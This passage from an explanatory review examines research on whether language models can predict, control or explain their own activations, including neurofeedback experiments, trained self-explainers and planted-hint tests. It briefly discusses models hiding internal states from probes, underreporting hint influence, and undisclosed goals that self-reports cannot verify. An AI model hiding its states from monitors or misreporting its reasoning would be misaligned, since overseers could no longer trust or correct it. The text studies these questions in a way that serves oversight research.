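In another type of experiment, models predict measurements of their own activations. In one such experiment, which Singh and colleagues re-examined, Ji-An and colleagues showed a model sentences about everyday actions, some of them morally wrong. Each sentence had a label of 0 or 1 calculated from the model's activations. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could predict the labels of new sentences, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

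But the labels followed the meaning of the sentences, so a model could succeed by noticing that kind actions had one label and cruel actions the other. Singh and colleagues removed this cue by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe that produced the measurements. The new labels still came from the model's activations, but no longer matched anything obvious in the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

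A second set of labels was based on the main directions in which the activations varied. Simple classifiers trained only on the *input embeddings*, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, predicted these labels at least as well as the model did.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues of prompts that contradict what a model has learned, for example by stating that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strong the learned belief and the prompt's belief each were in its activations. Llama 3 70B was right about the learned belief 46 per cent of the time. A classifier that saw only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" was right 50 per cent of the time.

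These results show that a model can succeed on the original tasks without reading its own activations, so an outsider with the text and a simple classifier could produce the same reports. They don't rule out that models can read their activations, because the shuffled labels may have been too hard to learn from a few examples, even for a model with some access.

### Can a model control its activations?

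Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control these measurements when told to. This matters for explanation because a model that can change its internal states at will might also hide them from probes. But the models could succeed by writing, or planning to write, a sentence about kindness, which would produce activations associated with kindness.

Aoki and colleagues removed that possibility by adapting *neurofeedback*, a method in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score computed from it. They told a model to repeat one fixed sentence and maximise a score, but not what the score measured. After each repetition, a probe scored the model's activations from 0 to 100 on a property such as how positive the sentence's sentiment was. The model received the score and repeated the sentence, for a total of 50 turns. Depending on the session, the score rewarded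 positive activations, rewarded negative ones, or was random.

If the models could control their activations, the probe's reading should rise in the first kind of session and fall in the second. In the main example, it rose in all three kinds, including the sessions with random scores. The researchers compared the final readings, and also the models' own descriptions of the sentence, across four open-weight models, three datasets and five layers. The difference between the two rewards was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45 of 120 comparisons, but every effect was small. These 45 included 24 of the 40 comparisons on sentiment but only 8 of the 40 on factual truth.

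Some of the successes may not reflect control. The two kinds of session showed the model different scores, and reading a run of high scores could itself make the activations more positive. The failures are also inconclusive, because a model might be able to report a state it cannot change. Aoki and colleagues suggest that current models may be less able to hide their internal states than earlier work implied, though the largest model they tested had 70 billion weights and newer models may differ.

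### Training a model to explain its own activations

A direct way to get better explanations is to use the results of experiments on a network as training data. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned models to answer three kinds of question about a target model:

- **Feature description:** what kinds of text activate a given direction in the target's activations?
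- **Activation patching:** how would the output change if researchers replaced a given activation?
- **Input ablation:** how would the answer change if they removed part of the input?

Their hypothesis was that a model trained to explain itself does so more accurately than other models trained to explain it. Barez and colleagues list this "privileged access hypothesis" among the four core hypotheses of research into the inner workings of networks. The results for patching and ablation support it. The table shows how often the explainer gave exactly the right answer:

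| Target and question | The target explains itself | The other model explains it | The target explains itself without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, patching | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, patching | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, ablation | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ablation | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

The ablation task uses the planted-hint test for training. The target saw a multiple-choice question with a line such as "Hint: The answer is B", and the explainer had to predict what the target would answer without the hint. The hint changed the answer in roughly half the cases, but before training Qwen reported a change in only 8.6 per cent. Training can correct this underreporting, which planted-hint studies keep finding, at least for one plain type of hint.

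It is less clear whether the explainer is examining its own internal states. For the patching question, researchers insert the replacement activation into the explainer's input in place of a word. Without this activation, Qwen's accuracy at explaining itself fell only from 64.0 to 59.9 per cent, which was still higher than Llama's accuracy with it. Most of Qwen's success must therefore come from the text of the question and its weights. Qwen may do well because it shares the target's knowledge of which city is in which country, including the mistakes.

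The feature descriptions point to another explanation for the advantage. The explainers had to describe both sparse autoencoder latents and whole activations for the target model, Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model scored the descriptions of latents against existing labels. The score for whole activations measures how well a description predicts where in a text the target's activations match the pattern.

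| Explainer | Latents | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a random translation layer | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a pre-trained translation layer | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without training (best of five attempts) | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The earlier version of Llama, a different model with almost the same activations as the target, described the target as well as the target described itself. The larger Llama has longer lists of activations, so it needs an extra layer to translate the target's into its own format. Training this layer first to line up the two models' activations raised the larger model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. With Google's Gemma 2 9B as the target, the version fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 57 at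 describing the original model's latents, while the original model scored 43 on its own.

Li and colleagues conclude that similarity between the activations of explainer and target predicts how well the explainer does. Singh and colleagues attribute this to architecture, because a model already works with activations in its own format, while a different model first has to learn to translate them. They make the same objection to *activation oracles*, which Karvonen and colleagues trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. Such a model can read activations well without having a special faculty of introspection.

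Starting from a copy of the target model has a practical advantage, whatever its source. With 0.8 per cent of the training data, Llama reached between 71 and 89 per cent of its final scores for describing itself. Qwen, whose final scores were lower, reached between 24 and 66 per cent of them. Each training example requires an experiment or a label, so starting from a copy could save a developer a great deal of work.

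Training also passes on the faults of the methods that supplied the answers. Li and colleagues checked 100 descriptions that the judge had scored at zero and found that about 44 per cent of these failures came from poor original labels. In one case, the label referred to technical terms about computation, but the latent was active on phrases such as "rather than". The explainer correctly described it as responding to contrasts, but the judge marked the description wrong.

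### Does a valid explanation need introspection?

An applicant who asks why a model refused a loan needs a true answer, whether or not it came from a second-order state. A patient who reads a thermometer is right about the fever, even though anyone else could have read it. Similarly, a trained explainer that reports how a past default affected the decision can give a valid input-output explanation, even if an outsider could have given the same one.

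The loan officer needs evidence that the reports are accurate, and the best evidence comes from interventions. Suppose the lender randomly chooses 1,000 applicants with a past default and asks the model whether its decision on each would change without the default. The lender then removes the default from each application and runs the model again. If the model's report matches the result 950 times, the lender can tell later applicants that such reports are wrong about 5 per cent of the time, give or take 1.4 percentage points. This support is weak because it shows only that a report is probably true, and it covers only this question and applicants like those in the sample.

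For a question this simple, the lender might as well rerun the model every time instead of relying on its self-report. Self-reports are more useful when checking every case would take too much computation but checking a sample is feasible, as with patching experiments on a large model. Li and colleagues see self-reports as a quick complement to such experiments, and warn that in high-stakes cases people must always validate the reports with more rigorous methods.

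The dispute about mechanisms matters because the mechanism determines where a report will fail. The rule that responds to large activations might score perfectly in a test where every injection made them larger. But it would miss an injection that left their size unchanged, and raise a false alarm when an odd prompt made them larger. Singh and colleagues recommend testing these cases. If a developer skips them, the measured error rate may hold only in the laboratory.

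### What training adds, and how far it carries over

Fine-tuning doesn't give a model any new access to its activations. Before training, Qwen had the same architecture and received the same inserted activation, but predicted the effect of patching correctly only 5 per cent of the time. It lacked a way to turn that information into a correct sentence. Similarly, MYCIN's explanation system could not have interpreted its rules without templates for their parts. Training also adds knowledge about the target and the task, which is probably why Qwen did so well even without the activation.

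This learning carries over to new examples of the same kind of question. Binder and colleagues' models could predict properties they had trained on, such as the second character of their response, in new datasets, but showed no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues found that training on instilled preferences improved reports of existing ones, but they tested only choices between options with several attributes. In Li and colleagues' study, training on latents raised Llama's score by 36 points on new latents but only about 6 on whole activations, compared with the best of five untrained attempts.

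Researchers can train and test a model's reports only where they already have another way to find the answer. This is a serious limit because they most want to ask about things they can't check, such as whether a model is pursuing a goal it hasn't disclosed. High accuracy on decision weights or planted hints gives little reason to trust a model's answer to that question.

Using a trained explainer also raises a simpler problem. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the explainer but not the target, so the two were no longer the same model. A lender using this method would need to keep the original model for its decisions and use the fine-tuned copy only to explain them. If it later updated the original model, it would have to test the explanations again.
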